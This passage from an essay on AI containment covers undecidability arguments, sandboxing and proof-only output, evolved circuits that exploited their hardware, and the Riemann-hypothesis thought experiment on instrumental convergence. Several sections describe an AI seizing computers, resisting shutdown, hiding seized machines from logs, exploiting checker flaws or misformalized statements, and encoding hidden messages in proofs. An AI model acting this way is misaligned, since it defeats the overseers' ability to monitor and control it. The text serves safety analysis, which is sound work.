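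Yampolskiy also quotes a reply from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. If we had to control a machine that had arrived from outer space, Russell writes, "we would be toast", but we get to design the machine ourselves. Yampolskiy agrees in theory, but expects that in practice somebody careless will build it first. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference attracts more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there might attract 100. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, he calculates, they have about a 9 percent chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91 percent chance of "an arbitrary AI".

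Attendance at a workshop is a weak basis for such a figure. More importantly, "arbitrary" no longer means what it does in the theorem, which is that a single checker must handle every possible program. A carelessly built AI is one particular program, and the theorem doesn't show that its properties are unprovable. They may well be extremely hard to prove, and Yampolskiy's worry about careless builders is reasonable, but that worry doesn't follow from Turing's proof.

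### Limiting what leaves the box

The argument first circulated in 2016, when the abstract of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* called strict containment "infeasible", where the published version has "impossible". One reader replied that sandboxing requires no forecast of what the program will do, only that the program can't send bits out except through a defined channel, with some extra precautions, such as a Faraday cage, against leaks through the hardware. A prison wall similarly doesn't depend on anyone predicting what the prisoners will do.

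This answers the objection based on the theorem, but it doesn't make containment easy. Something useful still has to leave the box, and somebody has to decide whether it is safe to act on. If the output is a program, the theorem's limit on checkers applies again, and if it is advice, a person has to judge it.

For some kinds of output, engineers can prove that the boundary holds. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves this for PocketFlow, a small piece of software that carries out an AI model's requests. The paper represents the AI as a procedure that could return any action PocketFlow recognises. Proof-checking software confirmed that, for every one of these actions, PocketFlow would produce only effects that its safety policy allowed. The proof doesn't depend on how clever the AI is or what it wants. It doesn't cover effects that bypass PocketFlow, such as those from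 a flaw in the operating system or the hardware, and it doesn't show whether what the AI writes is true.

A proof about the boundary also helps with an objection about systems that rewrite themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can in principle check one fixed version of a system on a finite machine. But no algorithm can determine, for every system free to rewrite itself, whether its next version will still be safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for narrow AI. A proof about the boundary doesn't need to be redone when the AI changes, because it already covers every action that any version could request, provided that the AI can't rewrite the boundary too. Gumbau Mezquita considers boxing a real option, but one with a serious drawback, since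 it limits what the system can do in the world. That seems right, and it is a better argument against boxes than undecidability is.

### A program that can only print yes or no

Suppose a short outer program runs an unknown inner program on a sealed computer for exactly one hour. It then stops the inner program, reads one bit of memory, and prints "yes" if the bit is 1 or "no" if it is 0. The inner program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture or plan a bank robbery, but the screen will show only "yes" or "no". We can prove this by reading the outer program, without knowing anything about the inner one, as long as the sandbox keeps the inner program from accessing the screen or the outer program's code.

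Nobody can reliably predict which word will appear. The time limit makes the question decidable, since we can find the answer by waiting an hour. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program. If one were, the inner program could run the checker on itself and set the bit to the opposite of the prediction. A chess engine's moves are unpredictable in a similar way, and its possible outputs are just as well known.

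Without the time limit, the outer program might wait forever, and a blank screen would be a third possible outcome. If it printed its answer as soon as the inner program finished, the delay would also carry information. The outer program avoids both problems by always waiting the full hour.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a more general version, in which a judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This works if the AI always stops and somebody can write a good judge, though writing the judge is usually the hard part. In their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they warn that the guarantee can fail when the AI runs in a loop as an agent, because the judge checks each output separately and not their combined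 effect. A limit on the total number of steps at least ensures that the loop ends.

Even the one-hour program is safe only in a limited sense. A patient can still die if a surgeon acts on a wrong "yes". The outer program also cannot control side effects such as heat and radio noise, which Alfonseca and colleagues could ignore because a Turing machine is an abstraction.

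## Circuits that evolved to use their own hardware

Real computers have a temperature and a power supply, which Turing machines don't have, but engineers design digital chips so that programmers can mostly ignore both. In the 1990s, a search program with no world model and no ability to plan evolved electronic circuits, scoring each candidate by switching it on and measuring its output. It produced a circuit that worked perfectly only near the temperature at which the circuit had evolved.

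### Telling two tones apart without a clock

Adrian Thompson presented the experiment at a conference in 1996 and published it in 1997 as *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. Its cells formed a 64 × 64 grid, and he used a 10 × 10 corner. Eighteen bits set what each cell computed and how it exchanged signals with its four neighbours, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

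The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and hold its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. That would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, over 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

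The search used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding, and started from 50 random strings. Each string configured the real chip, which then received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of the current strings, with higher-scoring strings more likely to become parents. Each offspring had two or three random changes on average. At about five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took between two and three weeks.

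None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one put out a constant 5 volts, and only noise lifted its score above zero. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 1,100, its output held almost steady at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the other tone. At generation 1,400, the output no longer followed that pattern, but it was now mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. By generation 2,800, high and low had swapped, which made no difference to the score. The output looked perfect by generation 3,500, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100.

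As the circuits evolved, the output showed waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. Designers treat each cell as a logic gate whose output is 0 or 1. Physically, a cell is a few transistors, and its voltage passes through every level in between. Digital design rules, such as waiting for the tick of a clock, give the voltages time to settle so that the in-between values don't matter. The score didn't reward following these rules, so the search kept circuits that scored well whether or not they followed them.

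### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which parts the circuit needed. About half of the cells and wires had no path to the output. He also had a program pick cells at random and fix each one at a constant 0 or 1, leaving it fixed if the score didn't fall. Only 32 cells couldn't be fixed without lowering the score, and some of them had no path to the output.

Fixing one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner had only a small effect, such as a stray pulse or a slight delay, but fixing another in the bottom-right severely disrupted the circuit, even though nothing used that cell's output. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Later work pointed to signal timing. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths where small delays matter most, and the circuit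 seems to measure time using some subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly the small, unintended amounts of charge stored in its parts.

The chip's case had stayed within 5°C of 31°C during the experiment, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson heated it to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output flickered for one of the two tones.

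*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories, adds that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson's original evidence for this was fairly modest. When he moved the best design to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

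Later experiments found a much stronger dependence on the individual chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, built the same simple oscillator by hand on four chips of one model, and it ran at frequencies from 9.4 to 9.9 MHz. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. Two gave no measurable output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that a tone discriminator, Thompson's original task, also evolved on a newer chip, so his result wasn't a fluke of one unusual device.

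### An oscillator that was really a radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, built a board of programmable switches that could connect plug-in components in any combination. He used it to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. An oscillator normally gets its timing from a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it at a known rate, but Layzell left capacitors out.

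Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the scoring rule for any signal above 60 Hz:

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The values f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings over 2 milliseconds. Besides a, the score includes 25,000k for a steady 25 kHz signal, 20,000k for a steady 20 kHz signal, and only 12,500k for a signal that averages 25 kHz but whose lowest reading is half its highest.

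In early trials Layzell rewarded only oscillation, but ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had almost no successes to improve on. He therefore added the first term, which rewarded any output, even noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. But on an oscilloscope, some circuits that had scored well showed weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts, with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. The circuits scored well because the waves were stable enough over the 2 milliseconds measured, which is only 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

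Retellings have exaggerated the story. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* credits the circuit with "a reliable sine wave" and describes the search as "escaping the boundaries of the simulation". The signal wasn't reliable, and the search didn't use a simulation, since the circuits were physical objects in a room full of computers from the start.

The researchers had considered that the laboratory might supply a signal. Below 60 Hz, their rule gives credit only for strength, because British mains electricity hums at 50 Hz and they didn't want to mistake the hum for oscillation. Some of the circuits still picked up a different outside signal, which the researchers hadn't anticipated.

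Other circuits depended on nearby laboratory equipment. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because current was flowing through it to ground. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Those oscillators didn't need the soldering iron. When the researchers loaded the same design onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if they set the board's switches in a different order from the original. Bird and Layzell think the circuit depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, and that a tiny disturbance in the power supply was enough to upset it.

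Accidents in other laboratories had similar results. Jason Lohn of NASA said in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that researchers sometimes powered a circuit through a faulty wire by mistake, and that repairing the wire often ruined many of the most promising designs. The search had selected those designs for how well they scored with the fault present.

### How a search can use a room it doesn't represent

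The search changed some bits in a string, which turned the board into a slightly different circuit. An instrument measured the circuit's output, and the program favoured strings with higher readings. The search stored only the strings and their scores, so it had no record of why a score was high. A transistor circuit that made its own wave and one that picked up a wave from a PC could both score well, so the search could keep either.

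Both scoring rules were narrow in the same sense as the test for factors of 8,633. But 89 divides 8,633 on every working computer, whereas an evolved oscillator's score could change when somebody moved it to a supposedly identical chip. Each score came from a physical measurement, so anything that affected the measurement could affect which circuits survived. In any search, if a candidate would score differently on another machine in another building, the search can make use of whatever accounts for the difference.

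This also makes side effects matter more. The PCs in the Sussex laboratory gave off radio noise, as a calculator does, but in this case a search selected circuits because of that noise.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not practically have produced the radio. The programmer has to specify how each outside influence affects each component, and includes only the influences that seem relevant, because simulating everything would take far too much computing. A simulated circuit can therefore respond only to influences the programmer included. If nobody has put radio waves in the simulation, no arrangement of simulated transistors will receive them. These experimenters ran their search on physical circuits, which correspond to the territory rather than the map in the earlier commuter example.

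Their own simulations support the argument. They simulated some of the successful oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, but the simulated versions didn't oscillate. A simulation of a circuit that needed the oscilloscope did work once they represented the oscilloscope as a resistor. So a simulation can include an outside influence, but only after somebody has found out that it matters.

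Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that built itself a new sense in this way. In 1958, the cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed current between electrodes in a dish of iron salts, where threads of metal grew and dissolved. He rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, which let more threads grow. In about half a day, the dish could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, though nobody had designed a part of it to detect sound.

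Programs in simulations can also do things their designers didn't intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that researchers trained to play Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The program learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, which exploited errors in the imitation and wouldn't have worked in the real game. In another case, programs learning to fight battles in StarCraft II found that if they left a certain area, the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Unlike the evolved circuits, the programs in both cases used only what was already in the software.

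### Fragile circuits, and what would have stopped them

The radio circuit had only ten transistors, and nobody needs to suppose it was clever. It is therefore good evidence against the common reassurance that a program without goals or plans will stay within the abstraction its designer had in mind. Such a program can go outside that abstraction if physical measurements decide which candidates survive.

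Half of Layzell's runs ended in genuine oscillators, even though the laboratory computers were available as a source of signals. The experiments therefore don't support Dharna and colleagues' much broader conclusion that a system able to achieve its goal by reaching outside its sandbox "will do so". A search can use an outside influence only if it happens to try a candidate that responds to it and that candidate scores better than its rivals. Layzell's rule made this more likely by rewarding amplified noise.

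The radio was also a weak example of escape. The circuit picked up signals from the PCs but did nothing to the PCs. It could use only what was present during scoring, and if the PCs had been switched off, it could not have looked for another source. By the adaptation test used earlier for the mouse and the chess engine, a finished circuit of this kind is not an agent. Thompson's search did adapt when he moved it to a new part of the chip, but only because he kept it running and scoring for another 100 generations. The search could never have tried to obtain a second chip, as a planner told to prove a hard theorem might.

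Designers can prevent much of this by changing how they score designs. The antenna engineer Derek Linden, whom Salon also interviewed, tested his evolved designs in one simulator, then in a more accurate one, and built only those that still looked promising. A design chosen that way can't depend on a faulty wire in the laboratory, though it may depend on a mistake in the simulator. Designers who do this give up the unusual circuits that made physical evolution attractive.

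Thompson wanted to keep the physical testing and vary the conditions instead. He planned to score every design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on one chip's quirks would do badly on the others. That should discourage circuits from relying on anything that differs between the chips. But if all ten chips were in the same room as the same PC, a circuit acting as a radio could still score well on every chip.

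## A machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 become rarer, though irregularly, further along the number line. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which encodes the primes, and conjectured that its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line in the complex plane. If so, the primes never stray far from their expected distribution, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Mathematicians failed to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years, which made it a good task to give an imaginary machine.

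In the thought experiment, people ask a very capable AI only to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The AI works out that more computing power would improve its chances, so it takes over other computers, builds new ones, and eventually turns all the matter it can reach into computing hardware, including the people who asked. It understands their request and has no hostility toward them. The evolved circuits could use only what was already in the room, but this AI can identify what would help and obtain it from elsewhere.

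Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, usually gets credit for this thought experiment. In his version, according to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, the machine takes over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports only that Minsky "once suggested" this, so the attribution is second-hand. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used a larger version, in which the machine converts the whole solar system, as an example of a "subgoal stomp", a failure in which a subgoal overrides the goal it was supposed to serve. The label fits because the machine pursues only the proof, which is a small part of what people care about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the solar-system version widely known.

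### From a proof to a power grab

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, generalized the argument. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of many designs would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources, unless their designers took care to prevent it. His opening example was a chess-playing robot that, unlike Stockfish, plans actions in the real world, where it resists being switched off and breaks into other machines.

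Bostrom called the underlying idea instrumental convergence. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* defines it as many different goals that "will all lead to the pursuit of similar subgoals". For people, the usual example is money, which helps whether someone wants to sail around the world or endow a hospital. Bostrom's list of subgoals for machines is close to Omohundro's, with better technology added.

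The Riemann machine scores each plan only by the probability that it ends with a valid proof. More computing power raises that probability, and being switched off early lowers it, so the highest-scoring plan includes getting more computers and staying switched on. Stuart Russell makes the point about staying switched on with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which *Shutdown Safety Valves* quotes, and he adds that the same goes for a machine calculating the digits of pi.

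Suppose the machine has a 90 percent chance of finding a proof on the computers it has been given, and a 95 percent chance if it seizes others. A proof is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, so the expected scores are 0.90 and 0.95, and the machine seizes the computers. It would do the same if the second figure were 90.001 percent, because the score includes no penalty for seizing them.

Small changes reverse the choice:

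| What changes | Expected score on the given computers | Expected score if it seizes others | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.95 | seize |
| Seizing computers costs 0.10 of a proof | 0.90 | 0.85 | stay |
| Seizing carries a 10 percent risk of shutdown before the proof is finished | 0.90 | 0.855 | stay |
| A deadline is so close that the time spent seizing cuts the chance of success to 80 percent | 0.90 | 0.80 | stay |

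Any penalty above 0.05 is enough to make seizure the worse choice, and so is any risk of shutdown above about 5.3 percent (1 − 0.90/0.95). A box mostly changes the third row. Locks and alarms make the seizure less likely to succeed, so the machine does better to spend its time on something else.

That protection weakens as the task gets harder. If the machine has only a 40 percent chance of success on its own computers, but still 95 percent on seized ones, it will accept any risk of shutdown below about 58 percent. A box that deters it from seizing computers for an easy theorem might not deter it for a difficult one. The penalties in the table also have to be part of the score the machine actually uses. If the score instead penalizes each computer that appears in a log, the machine has a reason to keep seized computers out of the log.

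The machine might keep working even after it finds a proof. Bostrom points out that a careful reasoner is never completely certain that it has reached its goal. A machine that is 99.99 percent sure of its proof could still raise its score slightly by building more computers to check it again. A penalty for further work also removes this incentive, since the machine would then run another check only if the gain exceeded the penalty.

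### Counting end states

The argument so far concerns one goal, but *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a result about most goals. A small example shows the idea.

An agent stands at a fork where the left branch leads to one end state, A, and the right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose between B, C and D. We don't know the agent's rewards, so we draw one for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent goes wherever the reward is highest. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent goes left with probability 1/4 and right with probability 3/4. With k end states on the right, the probability of going right is k/(k + 1).

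The result doesn't depend on the distribution. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest reward lands on B, C or D. Turner and colleagues generalise this kind of symmetry to larger environments and show that for most reward functions, the best policies there keep more options available. If A stands for being switched off and the other three states for things a running machine can do, most goals favour staying on.

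An agent that goes right still ends up in only one state, so "seeking power" here can simply mean keeping options open. The theorem also concerns perfectly optimal behaviour, in environments the agent knows, for goals that are in effect chosen at random. Machines don't get their goals that way, whether from people or from training. Turner later warned against treating the result as a forecast about trained systems.

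### A machine that can't see its own computer

For the story to work, the machine needs a world model that contains computers and represents their usefulness for finding proofs. It also needs actions that reach those computers and an objective that gives no weight to harm to everyone else. If any of these is missing, the machine does not spread to those computers.

A simple program can have the same goal as Minsky's machine. It generates every possible string of symbols in order of length and tests whether each one is a proof. But it meets only the last of the three conditions, because it has no model of any computer and can only write and test strings. It is a narrow-target computation, as harmless as the search for the factors of 8,633, and it would never reach a proof of any interesting length. Either kind of system could try to fulfil a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

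A much more powerful planner could also fail the first condition. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an idealised agent, AIXI, that uses a version of the universal prior to predict how its inputs will depend on its outputs, then picks the outputs with the highest expected reward. AIXI considers every computable environment, but its own calculation is not computable, so no environment it considers contains that calculation. It therefore models its calculation as happening outside the world and connected to it only through inputs and outputs, like a person playing a video game.

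Such an agent might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. It expects to keep receiving inputs and choosing outputs afterwards, because it does so under every hypothesis it has. Researchers call this the anvil problem. The agent could learn to be careful from minor damage, but not from damage that destroys it.

An agent that does not realise it is a program has no reason to protect or enlarge the hardware it runs on as a means of thinking better. This helps with containment, but the agent could still treat other computers as tools, just as someone who has never heard of neurons can still want a calculator. It might take over a data centre to search for proofs, or damage its own box by accident.

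Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General Agents Contain World Models* that an agent must have a world model if it can pursue a sufficiently wide range of goals with many steps. Their method recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever works 70 percent of the time. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways over 100 pulls: the lever works at most k times, or it works more than k times. The agent's first move shows which alternative it is trying for. A good agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69, and "at most k" from 70 upwards. The switching point shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a probability of about 0.7.

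The agent doesn't have to be perfect. The estimate gets more accurate as the agent improves or can handle longer goals. The proof assumes that the agent can fully observe a finite environment, and it doesn't apply to an agent whose goals extend only to the next step.

The theorem guarantees a model only of the environment in which the agent is competent. A program that can reach any goal on a chessboard must have a model of chess, but need not have one of electricity. So the theorem gives no reason to expect that a pure theorem prover has a model of data centres. It does give a reason to expect an AI agent to have a model of computers if the agent can reliably rent a server, install software on it and run a long job there, because these are multi-step goals about computers. Keeping the relevant knowledge out of an agent gets harder as the agent becomes more useful at such work.

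### Objections to instrumental convergence

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would do, and found less convergence than Bostrom did. Such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and allow more choices later. Gallow found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources, and concluded that these biases at best weakly support predictions of catastrophe. Thorstad (2024), in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, similarly argues that the existing theorems fall well short of showing that artificial agents would try to disempower humanity.

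These are good objections to a claim about nearly all goals. They are weaker against the argument about the Riemann machine, because its goal wasn't chosen at random. That argument depends only on the fact that more computing power helps with finding difficult proofs.

*Shutdown Safety Valves* points to the words "more or less" in Russell's claim that machines will protect themselves "given more or less any definite objective". An AI whose main goal is to be switched off is an exception, at least regarding survival. It might still gather resources if it couldn't reach the switch by itself, or to make sure that it stayed off. A designer can therefore choose a goal that conflicts with self-preservation, but such a goal isn't necessarily safe.

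Müller and Cannon (2022), in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, object that the story relies on two kinds of intelligence. The machine is supposed to be clever enough to outwit humanity but unable to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. One possible reply is that the machine could ask this question, but its score would not reward it for changing its goal. This is plausible for a machine that consists of a planner and a fixed score, but less clearly true of systems that learned from human writing and whose goals nobody wrote down.

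That difference seems to me the biggest weakness of the thought experiment as a prediction. Its machine has only one objective and pursues it without limit. *Shutdown Safety Valves* notes that a language model's output depends on its training and its other instructions as well as the prompt. A model asked for a proof may therefore act on much of what people normally mean by such a request. It may also act on something worse, such as a habit of finishing every task regardless of the consequences.

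### The proof of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also establishes the corresponding statement for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Alpöge published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics, rather than as an ordinary paper.

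Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release contained about 17 million lines across 175,187 files. The code included some 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments. Alpöge first wrote that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later called that figure a joke, and the real length was about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument.

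One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Referees can take months or years to check a human proof of this importance.

Mathematicians could move so quickly because they didn't have to follow the argument. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. One such rule lets you write down "B" once you have established "A" and "if A, then B". A program checks a step of this kind by comparing the symbols in three lines, regardless of what A means or why anyone would want B.

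Lean's rules are more elaborate, but the principle is the same. A fairly small program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects bad ones, so the rest of the system can be large and unreliable. The length of a proof affects only how long the kernel takes to check it, whereas a human referee would probably have stopped paying attention by page 40,000. Factoring is a simpler example. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying 89 by 97, even if they came from an unreliable source.

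*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records one of the independent checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written separately by other programmers, checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems and found no errors. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. It proves the same statements, and six kernels accepted it.

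### Who checks the checker

Several kernels are better than one because a flaw in a kernel could let a false proof through. This became a practical concern in 2026. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents had become very good at finding such flaws, including in Lean's own kernel. Some people wondered whether an AI with a hard theorem to prove might look for a flaw instead of a proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without explicit instructions.

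This would be a small version of the thought experiment. A machine that scores its options by whether the kernel accepts them would score a fake proof that passes as highly as a real one. It could submit the fake without leaving the box, since the file would be an ordinary output.

Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. Claude wrote most of the checker and its proof under his supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which is slightly circular. The proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and de Moura notes that the compiler that builds the checker might have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would now have to get past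 checkers with different code, compilers and authors, which seems very unlikely.

Running the proof files is a separate risk from believing them. A Lean file is a program, and compiling it can execute whatever commands its author put there. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of AI-written Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox first. His blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) explains that such code could in theory delete all his files. The Riemann checkers avoided the problem by exporting the proof as inert data, which the kernels could read without running any of the original code. This is the most ordinary form of boxing, and it worked even though no human could read the proof.

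### Taking only proofs from an untrusted AI

In posts on LessWrong in 2010, Christiano proposed using an AI that nobody trusts by accepting only proofs from it. He imagined a boxed and possibly hostile machine whose answers people would use only if a simple program could verify them. The program would reject a false proof, however good the machine was at deceiving people.

A correct proof can still carry a message. Suppose the machine writing the 17 million lines could choose once per line between two names, or between two orders of the same steps. Those choices could encode 17 million bits, enough for more than 5,000 pages of English at the earlier rate of 3,000 bits a page, and a kernel would not detect them. Anyone studying the proof would be reading text that an untrusted machine wrote.

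Rewriting the proof would destroy most hidden messages, provided the same AI didn't do the rewriting. A stricter operator could delete the proof after checking it and tell people only that it passed. The machine then communicates a single bit, and it can't make that bit a false "yes", though it could still withhold a proof it had found. Mathematicians would also learn nothing from the proof except that the theorem is true.

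The checker tests whether a proof establishes a particular formal statement. A person has to make sure that it is the right statement. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove the resulting statement. Mistakes are dangerous when they make a statement too easy to prove. For instance, any claim about all numbers that are both even and odd is true, because there are no such numbers. An AI rewarded for finished proofs would have a strong incentive to exploit such a mistake, and every kernel would correctly accept the proof.

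The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case in this respect. Loeffler and Stoll had already published a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and it was in Mathlib, Lean's community library, before the proof existed. It states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Without these exclusions, the statement would be false at s = −2, where the zeta function is zero but the real part of s is not 1/2. Experts could read the definition in a few minutes, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's files proved that exact statement.

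Other theorems need far longer definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, and its AI-generated Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He also found that about 38 of the roughly 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" might have assumed so.

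Most questions people want to ask a very capable AI have no formal statement. No one can state in Lean what makes a drug worth its side effects. An engineer can prove that a bridge will stand if the steel has a certain strength and the wind stays below a certain speed, but the proof doesn't show that either condition holds. Proof-only output therefore suits mathematics and some software, and other questions need other ways of limiting the AI's answers.

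The checkers also don't test how the machine found the proof. A kernel returns the same result for the same file whether the search ran on one rented server or on a million stolen ones. In Minsky's story, six kernels could accept a correct proof even if the machine had killed everyone while searching for it. Limiting the machine's output to a proof doesn't prevent side effects like these, which are the whole subject of the thought experiment. To deal with them, the operators have to limit the machine's hardware, network access and permissions while it is working.

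### The thought experiment after the proof

Unlike in Minsky's story, an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without destroying the Earth. The task itself did not require a planet's worth of computers.

The thought experiment assumes that extra resources would improve the chance of success, not that the task is impossible without them. In the worked example, the machine has a 90 percent chance of success on its original computers. If it acquires more resources anyway, it is just as dangerous as it would be if its original chance were poor.

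The event also didn't test the machine in the story. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta* report that contrasts this repeated, expert-guided work with results from a single prompt. Claude's training had given it many aims besides finding proofs, and a person saw its output along the way. It probably met the first condition, since its training text was broad enough to cover what computers are for. It differed on the other two from Minsky's machine, which acts alone and has no goal except the proof. One success with a supervised system and no reported incident is weak evidence about an unsupervised system with a single goal. It isn't evidence for the catastrophe either, and the published checks weren't designed to record what else happened during the search. Evidence about systems taking resources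 that nobody gave them has to come from other cases, such as the test environments that failed in 2026.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson, calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI, and compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

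The proof supports part of this argument, which is about ability. An AI that can find a path through 17 million lines of mathematics can probably handle long plans in other subjects where it gets reliable feedback. Whether it would use that ability to obtain more computers depends on the other two conditions, which a better theorem prover doesn't automatically satisfy. But greater ability does make a sandbox less secure, because a more capable planner is more likely to get past the same safeguards and so has a higher expected score for trying.

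The hypothesis also happened to have a proof. A machine with no other aim, no deadline and no penalty for further work could stop, or nearly stop, once it found one. If the statement had been impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, the same machine would have kept searching, and each additional computer would still have seemed slightly useful.

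## The route planner as a model for safe AI

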